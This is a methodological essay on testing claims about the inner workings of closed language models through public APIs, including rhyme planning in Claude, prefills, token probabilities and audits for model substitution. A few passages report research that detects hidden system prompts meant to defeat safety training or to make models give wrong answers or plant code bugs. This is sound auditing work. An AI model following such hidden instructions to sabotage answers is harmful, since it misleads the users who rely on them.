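- The prompt triggers the mechanism. Haiku places line breaks reliably by about the third line of a passage, so a prompt with only one complete line might never set the counting in motion.
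- The mechanism drives the output. A model might keep an accurate count and still ignore it, for example because its developer has trained it to write replies without fixed line widths.
- No second pathway masks the mechanism. Haiku had both a two-step path and a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and either might hide a change in the other.

If the prediction fails, the tester knows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The calculation can include the chance that an assumption is wrong. Suppose each of the three assumptions has an independent 80% chance of holding, so the probability that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Suppose also that if any of them fails, the model passes the short-word test 10% of the time, as it would under the rivals. The chance of a pass if the claim is true is then 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1, which is about 0.51 instead of 0.9.

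A pass now raises the tester's confidence from 0.60 to 0.88, compared with 0.93 in the simpler calculation. A failure lowers it only to 0.45, compared with 0.14 before. Doubtful assumptions therefore weaken the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass.

Controls can recover some of this lost evidence. The tester can mix the short-word passages with ordinary ones, for which the claim and its rivals make the same prediction. If the model gets the ordinary passages wrong too, the prompt has probably failed to trigger any line-breaking procedure, and the test provides little evidence about the claim. If it fails only on the short-word passages, the assumptions are more likely to hold and the failure is stronger evidence.

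Masking is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in their parenthesis models by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, unusual prompts are the best place to look for a mechanism's effects, although they are also the most likely to break the other assumptions.

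After a failed test, it is reasonable to blame an assumption and keep the claim if the new explanation leads to another test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how the philosopher Imre Lakatos treated such adjustments as a normal part of science. Researchers keep a theory's hard core and adjust a "protective belt" of other hypotheses around it, and the program is healthy as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions. Karl Popper similarly objected to saving a theory with changes that nobody can test independently. For example, the tester might decide that the short words made the model treat the passage as a poem, and could test this by adding an email header to the same passage. If the tester simply drops the failed result, no test can count against the claim.

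### Predictions and explanations fitted afterwards

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the same data afterwards. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person sees the results of 99 coin flips, repeats them, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 flips in advance, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last flip, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

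John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data does not in itself make the hypothesis stronger. Keynes argued that people who do this usually have some other reason for the hypothesis, and that this reason is what strengthens it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "weak predictivism" for the related view that prediction matters because it is a sign of some other strength in a theory.

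Testers of language models need only this weak version. Their usual problem is that a tester who has already read the replies can choose which prompts to count, where to set the threshold and how to interpret the claim, and can probably find a combination that fits. The chance of finding a fit may be nearly as high if the claim is false, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Writing down these choices before reading the replies prevents testers from adjusting them to fit.

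It is still legitimate to fit a hypothesis to data when few choices remain open. Colin Howson gave the example of drawing many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and estimating the share of black tickets from the draws. The draws support the estimate well even though it was derived from them. Similarly, a tester can estimate a model's preferred line width from its replies if the rest of the account is fixed.

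Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several related qualities of a good explanation. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions on a few of the possible results, which makes it easier to refute. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change that makes it fit the data better also adds at least as much complexity. "The model counts characters" does well on both, whereas "the model has some sense of layout" would fit almost any set of line breaks.

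### Several tests with the same flaw

When tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a model passes three tests, each with a 0.9 chance of a pass if the claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the three together have a ratio of 27, which would raise confidence in the claim from 0.60 to 0.98.

Now suppose all three tests use famous speeches, and there is a 20% chance that the model has memorized them and their line breaks. If it has, it will pass every test whether or not it counts characters. If it hasn't, and it doesn't count characters, it has a 0.125 chance of passing each test. A model that doesn't count therefore still has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3 chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing all three is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.20, compared with 0.3³ = 0.027 if the tests were independent.

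If a model that does count has an independent 0.9 chance of passing each test, three passes have a combined ratio of about 3.6 and raise confidence to 0.84, compared with 0.82 after a single pass. More tests on famous speeches would hardly help, and all of them together would provide less evidence than one test on newly written text, because their combined ratio can't exceed 5 while a 20% chance of memorization remains.

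Shared flaws are easy to overlook because the tests can look different. A hundred rewordings of a prompt aren't a hundred independent tests if they all contain the same speech, or if the same faulty program scores all the replies.

### Whether known mechanisms predict behavior

All of this assumes that a claim about a mechanism can be used to predict what a model does on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this on open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They took mechanisms that earlier research had identified on familiar prompts and used them to predict whether the model would answer altered prompts correctly.

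They used five tasks:

- name the person in a short story who receives an object
- say whether a price falls within a given range
- name the country a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- follow an instruction to pretend not to know the *Harry Potter* books

The alterations left each task the same but made the model less accurate. For example, the researchers replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, or added "The correct answer is A" as a fifth option on an exam question.

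The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still using the known mechanism. In the city task, the model works out the country before writing it, and the researchers had located the internal activity that carries the country. They copied this activity from a new prompt into the model's runs on other prompts that it had answered correctly. If those runs then produced the new prompt's answer, the mechanism appeared to be working, and the method predicted that the answer was right.

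For comparison, Huang and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to its own output, and also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of a correct answer in the model's activity. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The results below are for one alteration per task, with the best variant of each method where there were several:

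| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, before and after | Output probabilities | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price range, new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City, prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam, misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
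| *Harry Potter*, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten settings the researchers tried, including these five. It improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller or absent on familiar prompts. On unaltered exam questions it scored 0.785, while output probabilities scored 0.810, perhaps because questions on law and algebra share little beyond their multiple-choice format.

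In a further experiment on the city task, the gap between the two methods depended on the two example cities that began each prompt, which were always from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and output probabilities scored 0.933 and simulation 0.932. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for output probabilities fell to 0.739, while the score for simulation was almost unchanged at 0.931.

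These results are good evidence that claims about mechanisms can predict behavior, since a mechanism found on one set of prompts helped to predict failures on another. Outsiders cannot run the simulation, however, because it requires access to the model's internal activity on every new prompt. Huang and colleagues also predicted only whether an answer would be right, which is not enough to distinguish between two mechanisms that fail in different ways. And they relied on people having already worked out at least part of the mechanism for each task.

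Li and colleagues found that parenthesis models with attention heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of these heads followed the rule less often, but models with another type followed it more often. In the second group, the presence of the heads had correctly predicted the rule even though the heads worked against it. A successful prediction can therefore support a claim about which rule a model follows even if researchers are wrong about what a particular component does.

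Predicting a model's behavior on harder tasks remains difficult even with full access to the model. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. The organizers write a short program for each problem so that they can change details, such as the sides of a triangle, and compute the new answer. In trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its internal activity was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike Huang and colleagues' simulation, neither method started from a known mechanism.

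## What stands between the interface and the model

Anthropic's researchers ran the model itself when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a tester with API access reaches a model only through a commercial service. The company may have added instructions to the prompt, let the model produce hidden reasoning before answering, or changed the model since the last experiment. Any of these can produce an effect that looks like the work of the mechanism being tested, or hide the mechanism's real effect.

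### Instructions, tools and filters

A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message. In a chat app, the company writes this prompt and usually keeps it secret, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). This is a problem for experiments because small changes in a prompt can considerably alter a model's answers.

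Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its Claude apps (Willison, 2026). The page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has one prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026. Someone who ran the same experiment in the app under both prompts could have obtained different replies even if the model had stayed the same.

Testers who use the API can write their own system prompt and choose which tools to offer the model. The choice of tools matters most for arithmetic, because a model with a calculator makes fewer mistakes, and testers need those mistakes to learn how the model adds.

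Newer Claude models also run behind classifiers, programs that can decline a request. The API labels these replies as refusals, so a tester can count them separately. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* describes one category of refusal that covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. This could interfere with tests that ask a model how it solved a problem. Developers can also have the service retry some declined requests on the older Claude Sonnet 5, so a tester who uses this option may mix replies from two models in the same set of results.

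### Hidden reasoning and the loss of prefills

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the API may return only the answer. Hidden reasoning spoils any test that depends on an immediate reply. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first write "Dallas is in Texas" where the tester can't see it, so a correct answer would not be evidence that it can combine the two facts internally. A model could also draft a couplet in its hidden reasoning and copy it out, so the rhyme word would exist before the visible line began, whether or not the model had planned it when drafting.

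Sonnet 5.5 reasons by default, and its replies omit the reasoning text. Testers can turn reasoning off with a setting called "between_tools", and if they offer no tools, the reply then contains only the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 also reasons by default, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says a reply starts immediately if the developer forces the model to use a tool. A tester could therefore define a dummy tool with a single field for the answer, although filling in a form is a slightly different task from continuing a text.

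When Haiku 5.5 reasons, the API normally returns an empty block in place of the reasoning, so testers can tell that the model reasoned. Discarding those replies would leave too many easy prompts in the sample, because at low settings the model tends to skip reasoning on simpler requests.

Prefills have become scarce too. In 2025 Anthropic still recommended them to developers as a "powerful technique". Most of its current models now reject them:

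| Model | Prefill | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepts it when reasoning is off | Off by default |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rejects it | Off by default |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rejects it | On by default, with an off setting |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rejects it | On by default, with an off setting |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejects it | On by default, with an off setting |
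| Claude Fable 5.1 | Rejects it | No off setting |

The entry for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's guide to that model. Instead of prefills, Anthropic suggests quoting the unfinished text in the user's message and asking the model to continue it. This is a poor replacement in an experiment, because the model is following an instruction about a quotation and may rewrite the words the tester wanted to hold fixed.

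Sonnet 4.5, which accepts prefills, left Anthropic's own API on November 30. Haiku 4.5 is thus the only active Claude model that these guides list as accepting a prefill, and it may be retired soon. Anthropic promised on its *Model deprecations* page to keep it until at least October 15, 2026. That date has passed, though the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

### Random replies and missing probabilities

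Estimating a model's probabilities from repeated replies works only if the service draws tokens according to those probabilities. Many services adjust them first with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the service raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives "rabbit" a probability of 60% and "habit" 40%. At temperature 1, the words appear in those proportions. At 0.5, the service squares the probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling "rabbit" appears 69% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the temperature can't work back from 69% to 60%. With only two possible words, an unknown but constant temperature would at least not change which of two prompts makes "rabbit" more likely.

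Testers are losing control over the temperature setting. Anthropic removed it from the API version of October 21, 2026. Earlier versions still exist, but in those, models from Claude 4.7 onward accept only the default value. According to LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes no temperature setting while reasoning is on. Michaelov and colleagues point out that closed services don't offer fully repeatable output even when testers can set the temperature. Differences in hardware, software and numerical precision can also change a reply, and companies rarely disclose these details.

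Token probabilities would avoid much of the sampling, but they have become harder to get:

- Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced. A user in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that requests to two preview models had suddenly begun to fail. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.
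- OpenAI's service has returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which a developer quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* The same developer still received some probabilities from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reference for developers warns that the available settings differ by model, especially among newer reasoning models.
- Anthropic's guides for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 mention no option for token probabilities, so anyone testing these models should plan to estimate them by sampling.

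Services that report token probabilities normally give them only for the few most likely tokens. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that lets researchers get the probability of any token they choose. In their example of why this matters, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if neither is its first choice. Asking the model which word is more likely tests something else, because a model can't directly read its own probabilities.

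Sampling is a slow way to estimate a word's probability when the word is rare. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all in 1,000 replies.

### Can a tester credit the model with the behavior?

Michaelov and colleagues use these facts to argue that behavioral research on closed products is generally unreliable. They call the central difficulty the credit assignment problem. A reply depends on the system prompt, the language model or models, the tools, the method of choosing tokens, and the filters. Outsiders see only the final text and cannot switch off the parts around the language model one by one, so they cannot reliably tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from one of those parts.

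Michaelov and colleagues describe two problems besides credit assignment. The product may change between experiments (versioning), and researchers can't see probabilities or internal activity (information restriction). Some research is possible despite all three problems. One impressive reply is enough to show that a system can do something, and a mathematical proof is equally good whichever part of the product wrote it. But inferring how a model works from its behavior would require solving all three, which Michaelov and colleagues consider possible only in principle. They see no reliable solution to credit assignment today. Companies could provide one by offering the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

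The argument is strongest against experiments in a chat app. On a documented API, the tester controls the visible instructions and tools, can recognize refusals, and can turn off reasoning on several models. The tester still has to take the company's word that nothing else intervenes, and the documentation can be incomplete. *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports settings that some models reject without warning and a default amount of reasoning that keeps changing from one GPT-5 model to the next.

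Anyone who tests Anthropic's account of what happens inside Haiku already trusts the company about experiments that outsiders can't repeat, so it would be strange to dismiss its documentation as worthless.

The credit assignment problem is also more serious for some tests than for others. Suppose a model breaks its lines correctly even when the words are unusually short, and the tester concludes that it counts characters. If the company's software had wrapped the text after the model wrote it, the software would be responsible for the correct line breaks. A secret instruction to keep lines under 50 characters would weaken the tester's conclusion less, because the model would still have to work out when it had reached 50.

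Many tests compare the replies to two prompts, and a fixed system prompt is present both times. It would mislead the tester only if it affected one reply more than the other, in the direction the claim predicts. A tester can therefore treat the hidden parts of a product as additional rival mechanisms, and list and weigh them like any others. A calculator is a serious rival in a test of addition, as is a private draft in a test of rhyme, but other components may have no plausible way to produce the predicted difference.

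### Updates and retired models

The name of a product doesn't always identify a fixed model. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. A name may also be an alias for another name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests to "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers should record the most specific name available and the date. Anthropic describes "claude-haiku-5-5" as a fixed identifier, which partly solves the versioning problem, but a fixed name is useful only while the company keeps the model running.

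The models behind the best-known claims are no longer available. Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic steered in a 2024 public demonstration about the Golden Gate Bridge, has been unavailable through the company's API since July 21, 2025. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the rhyme study, on February 19, 2026.

Other companies' cloud services kept them a little longer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* page from the spring gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an end date of June 19, 2026, and Anthropic now lists it as retired on Bedrock and Google Cloud as well. Claude 3 Sonnet remained available in a few regions until the autumn. The last end date in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* was November 27, 2026, for central Canada. AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer, but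 the public routes that Anthropic and AWS document are closed.

Outsiders can therefore no longer run new behavioral tests on either model. They can reanalyze saved replies or test a successor. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has not given a date.

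A test on a successor is much weaker evidence about the original. Suppose a tester is 60% confident that Claude 3.5 Haiku counted characters to place its line breaks, and runs the short-word test from the previous section on Haiku 4.5. Models that count characters pass with a probability of 0.9, and others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that Haiku 4.5 has a 70% chance of counting characters if 3.5 Haiku did, and a 30% chance if it didn't. The probability of a pass is then

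- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 if the claim about 3.5 Haiku is true
- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 if it is false

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.9. A pass raises confidence in the original claim from 0.60 to 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the same test on 3.5 Haiku. A failure lowers it to 0.44, compared with 0.14 on 3.5 Haiku.

One reason to expect differences between generations is that Haiku 5.5 splits text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5. If the average token used to be four characters long, it would now be about three, so a model that estimates line length from the number of tokens would need a different conversion from tokens to characters. Tests on current models are more useful for checking the broad claim that Claude plans its words in advance, because Anthropic did not restrict that claim to one version.

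### Checking which model an API serves

Testers also need to know that the service is running the model it names. A company that hosts someone else's open model can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantized copy, whose weights are stored less precisely and so take up less memory.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) detects such substitutions by comparing the service with a copy of the model on the tester's computer. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the API and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At every token in a reply, the local copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the tester takes the natural logarithm of the rank of the token that appears. The score is the average of these logarithms. A reply whose four tokens had ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2 would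 score (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4, or 0.52.

If the API serves the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100 local scores. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the API's replies should fall in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, checks whether the positions are too uneven to be due to chance.

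The researchers used 100 prompts per trial, replies of up to 30 tokens, and a 5% threshold for false alarms. They simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over that range. A perfect detector would score close to 1.

| Change to the model | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantized copy | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
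| 8-bit quantized copy | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hidden system prompt meant to defeat safety training | Not tested | 0.89–0.90 | 0.86–0.89 |

The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) within the first pass through the new data. But it could barely detect 8-bit copies, which store weights more precisely than 4-bit copies do. Such a small difference might not disturb an experiment with large effects, but it could matter for one that relies on rare words.

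The method flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at one commercial host and 99% at another. It flagged Gemma in 31% of trials at one host and Mistral in 19% at another. When the researchers moved the same models to a different graphics chip, it flagged them in only 6% to 9% of trials, so ordinary hardware differences probably do little harm to most behavioral tests. A positive result shows that the outputs differ from the reference but doesn't identify the cause.

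The method requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude. It is more useful to researchers who study an open model through a hosting company.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tell models apart without a local copy. After a model answers a question, they ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it thinks its answer is correct, and record the probability of "yes" each time. A simple classifier learns to identify models from these probabilities. It could often distinguish models of different sizes almost perfectly, even within one family.

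A similar classifier recognized when a hidden system prompt had told OpenAI's models to misbehave. For GPT-4o mini, it was right 93% of the time when the prompt called for wrong answers and 100% of the time when it called for bugs in computer code. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 87% and 99%. The models' replies about themselves don't have to be true, as long as different models reply differently.

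Where an API reports no probabilities, a tester can estimate them by repeating each question and counting the answers. Sam and colleagues found that using these counts instead of reported probabilities lowered the score by less than two points out of 100 in a related task, predicting whether GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. They did not report the same comparison for telling models apart.

The classifier needs examples from each model before it can recognize that model. A tester could record a closed model's fingerprint at release and check it again before each experiment. A changed fingerprint would suggest that the model, its instructions or some other part of the service was different. A match would suggest that the service had stayed the same since the first recording, but not that it was ever identical to the model in the company's paper.

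The alternative to API access is to work inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement for outside evaluators in October 2026, and OpenAI announced one in November.

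## Testing rhyme planning with prompts and prefills

The best-known claim about the inner workings of a closed model is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the second line, by combining the sound it needed with a meaning that fit.

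The team then suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they steered at the line break. The candidates also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

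In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word.

The 70% figure measures how well an injected word controls the line, not how often the model settles on an ending by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the experiment on token positions covers a single poem and that nobody outside Anthropic has checked it from end to end.

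### Planning and improvisation

The main alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model writes the line word by word and chooses the rhyme only at the last word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word.

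A model could plan forward without planning backward. It might have "rabbit" ready at the line break, write six words that aren't influenced by it, and then write it. Its lines would look the same as those of a model that improvises, so outsiders can test only for backward planning.

Good rhymes are weak evidence that a model plans ahead, since a model can also improvise them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's small Gemma-2-2B improvised on a poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku planned, and both models wrote valid poems. One early user of ChatGPT concluded that it kept to memorized rhymes and very regular stanzas. A model that writes this way will usually have a suitable word available at the end of a line even if it didn't plan one.

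Suppose a model that plans its rhymes succeeds 95% of the time and one that improvises succeeds 85% of the time. One successful rhyme then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises a tester's confidence in planning from 0.60 to 0.63. More couplets would help only if the tester knew both rates precisely, and nobody knows how often a Claude model would rhyme if it improvised.

Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism between the two in the larger models of Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. These models write most of the second line with little planning, then, near its end, retrieve the sound they need from the end of the first line. This late retrieval may shape the last few words, but not the whole line.

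No one appears to have published any of the tests proposed below for Claude or another closed model, although researchers have run the first test and parts of the others on open models. In all of them, the model must answer without hidden reasoning, where it could draft the couplet first.

### Removing the first line

If a model writes the second line of a poem to lead up to a rhyme, that line should still suggest the rhyme after the first line is removed. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a regeneration test to check this. In one example, a model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", have the model supply a new last word, and check whether it rhymes with "brick".

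The researchers used ten rhyme families, which are groups of rhyming words such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first lines, and 20 per family served as test prompts. Each model completed every prompt 50 times, producing 1,000 couplets per family. To estimate how many regenerated words would rhyme with the missing line by chance, they measured how often words from the other nine families appeared in the same place.

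Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without any steering, every model brought back the original rhyme more often than chance. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better.

If the model improvises, the result should be at chance level, because the rhyme would not affect the words before the last one. But a model could pass without planning, because the first line sets the topic as well as the rhyme. A line about the moon tends to lead to a second line about darkness, which "night" completes well whether the first line ended in "light" or in "glow".

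Pairs of first lines that differ only at the end remove most of this problem. Jacopin used such pairs to experiment on a model's internals, and they would work equally well through a public interface. The tester could collect second lines for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and for "He saw a carrot and had to bite", delete the first lines and the last word of each second line, and count how often the remaining text in each set leads to words like "rabbit" and how often to words like "night". Both sets are about a hungry animal and a carrot, so a difference would probably come from the rhyme.

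The comparison also corrects for common rhymes. Suppose that, whatever the first line is, 10% of lines end in "-ight" words and 1% end in words from each of the other families. The rate for the "-ight" family would then exceed the average of the others without any planning. These differences cancel out in an average over all ten families, as in the results for the 23 models, but they could mislead someone who tested a single family.

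The test reduces the original couplet to "His hunger was like a starving". Many people would finish this with "wolf" or "dog". The model might seldom finish it with "rabbit", even though Anthropic's researchers found that word represented inside the model before it began the line. A model planning backward from "rabbit" only has to write a line that suits the word, and the same line can suit "wolf" better.

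Some lines barely fit their endings. Gemma 2 9B, one of the 23 models, also wrote that the brick house stood "impervious to trick", and few readers would guess "trick" from the earlier words. A failure on one couplet is therefore very weak evidence against planning, and the tester needs to average results over many couplets.

Automatic scoring can also miss rhymes that span two words. Jacopin's program uses a pronouncing dictionary to compare words from their last stressed vowel onward. If the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit", the program would compare "rabbit" with "it" and find no rhyme. For two-word rhymes like this, the tester has to write a list of acceptable endings before collecting the replies.

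Familiar verse is a more serious confound, because a model that copies a known poem can recall the last word without planning it. Newly written first lines make copying less likely, but the model can still use stock phrases such as "in the dead of", which leads to "night" in any context. With paired first lines, however, a stock phrase can be evidence of planning. If the model writes "in the dead of" more often when it needs to rhyme with "bite", it has chosen the phrase because "night" rhymes.

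The model may have chosen the rhyme word only a few words before the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of backward planning in Qwen3's couplets, but models from the same family pass the regeneration test. Both results can hold if most of the passes come from short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen3-14B had features for a specific rhyme word shortly before writing that word, for example before "in the night".

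A tester can look for earlier planning by deleting more of the line. With the carrot couplet, the tester would give the model "His hunger was like a", then only "His hunger was", and have it write the rest each time. If even the first few words make the missing rhyme more likely, late retrieval becomes a poor explanation. Finding no such effect would show little, because almost anything can follow "His hunger was".

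Even a clear pass would not show that the plan is stored at the line break. Qwen3-32B passed, but Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that it relied on the last word of the first line throughout and made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break.

The regeneration test is the easiest of these tests to run on a closed model, because the closed model only has to write the couplets. An open model could supply the missing words, so the tester could read the probability of every rhyme and would need no prefill. This would also work on saved couplets from retired models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open model might miss some of the closed model's habits, which would make planning harder to detect, but this should rarely create a false difference between paired first lines.

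### Choosing "a" or "an"

An English speaker who says "an" has usually already chosen a next word that starts with a vowel sound. The same applies to a language model, and predicting the noun helps it predict the article. Training on next-word prediction can therefore encourage some planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They compared five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", but only the largest reached that level for "an". The two smallest always preferred "a", the more common article.

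Smaller models could fail even when they could work out the later word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", some could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". So a tester should check that a closed model chooses correctly between "a" and "an" in ordinary sentences before using these articles to study its rhymes.

The original couplet doesn't suit this test because "rabbit" and "habit" both take "a", and the article in "a starving rabbit" depends on "starving". The tester could change the first line to "He saw a carrot and let out a howl" or "He saw a carrot and let out a bark", and start the second line with "And circled around it just like". The "howl" version could lead to "an owl" and the "bark" version to "a shark".

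The tester has to compare how often "an" appears after the two first lines, because agreement between the article and the noun isn't enough to show planning. A model that improvises and happens to write "a" would then choose a rhyme starting with a consonant. If it chooses the rhyme only at the last word, though, the first line's sound should make no difference to the article. Suppose "an" appears in 30% of 200 replies after "howl" and in 10% of 200 after "bark". The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

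The gap could still have another cause, since a howl may suggest the common phrase "just like an animal" more strongly than a bark does. The tester can repeat the experiment while asking for two sentences of prose, where the rhyme no longer matters, and subtract any difference that remains. The tester can also read what follows "an", since the next word could be an adjective, as in "an angry shark".

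Early experiments with GPT-3 ran into similar problems. In one, the prompt described an orange predator from India, and the model had to continue after "an". It wrote "Indian tiger". In another, GPT-3 was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" when the answer was "orangutan", perhaps because people write both "a orangutan" and "an orangutan". Nouns with only one accepted article make better tests.

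A clear effect in the article test would count strongly against pure improvisation, because the rhyme would have influenced an earlier word. But the article comes immediately before the rhyming noun, so a model that retrieves the rhyme only near the end of the line would show the same effect. The test therefore provides little evidence that the model had already retrieved the rhyme at the line break.

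### Prefilled openings

On models that still accept prefills, a tester can write the start of the second line. The opening "His hunger was like a" suits "rabbit" and makes "habit" unlikely, while "His hunger was a powerful" does the reverse. The obvious test, which may be misleading, is to give the model each opening and see whether it ends the line with the matching word.

That result would hardly distinguish between the mechanisms, because the start and end of a finished line fit together whether the model chose the end first or last. A model that improvises would pick the rhyme that fits the opening. A model that plans might do the same, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both words active at the line break and could switch from one to the other.

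A better comparison uses openings that the model wrote for a different rhyme. If the model plans the start of a line to fit its ending, it should rhyme less often after these openings than after ones it wrote for the current rhyme. If it only improvises, it should rhyme equally often after both, as long as the openings are equally natural and on the same topic.

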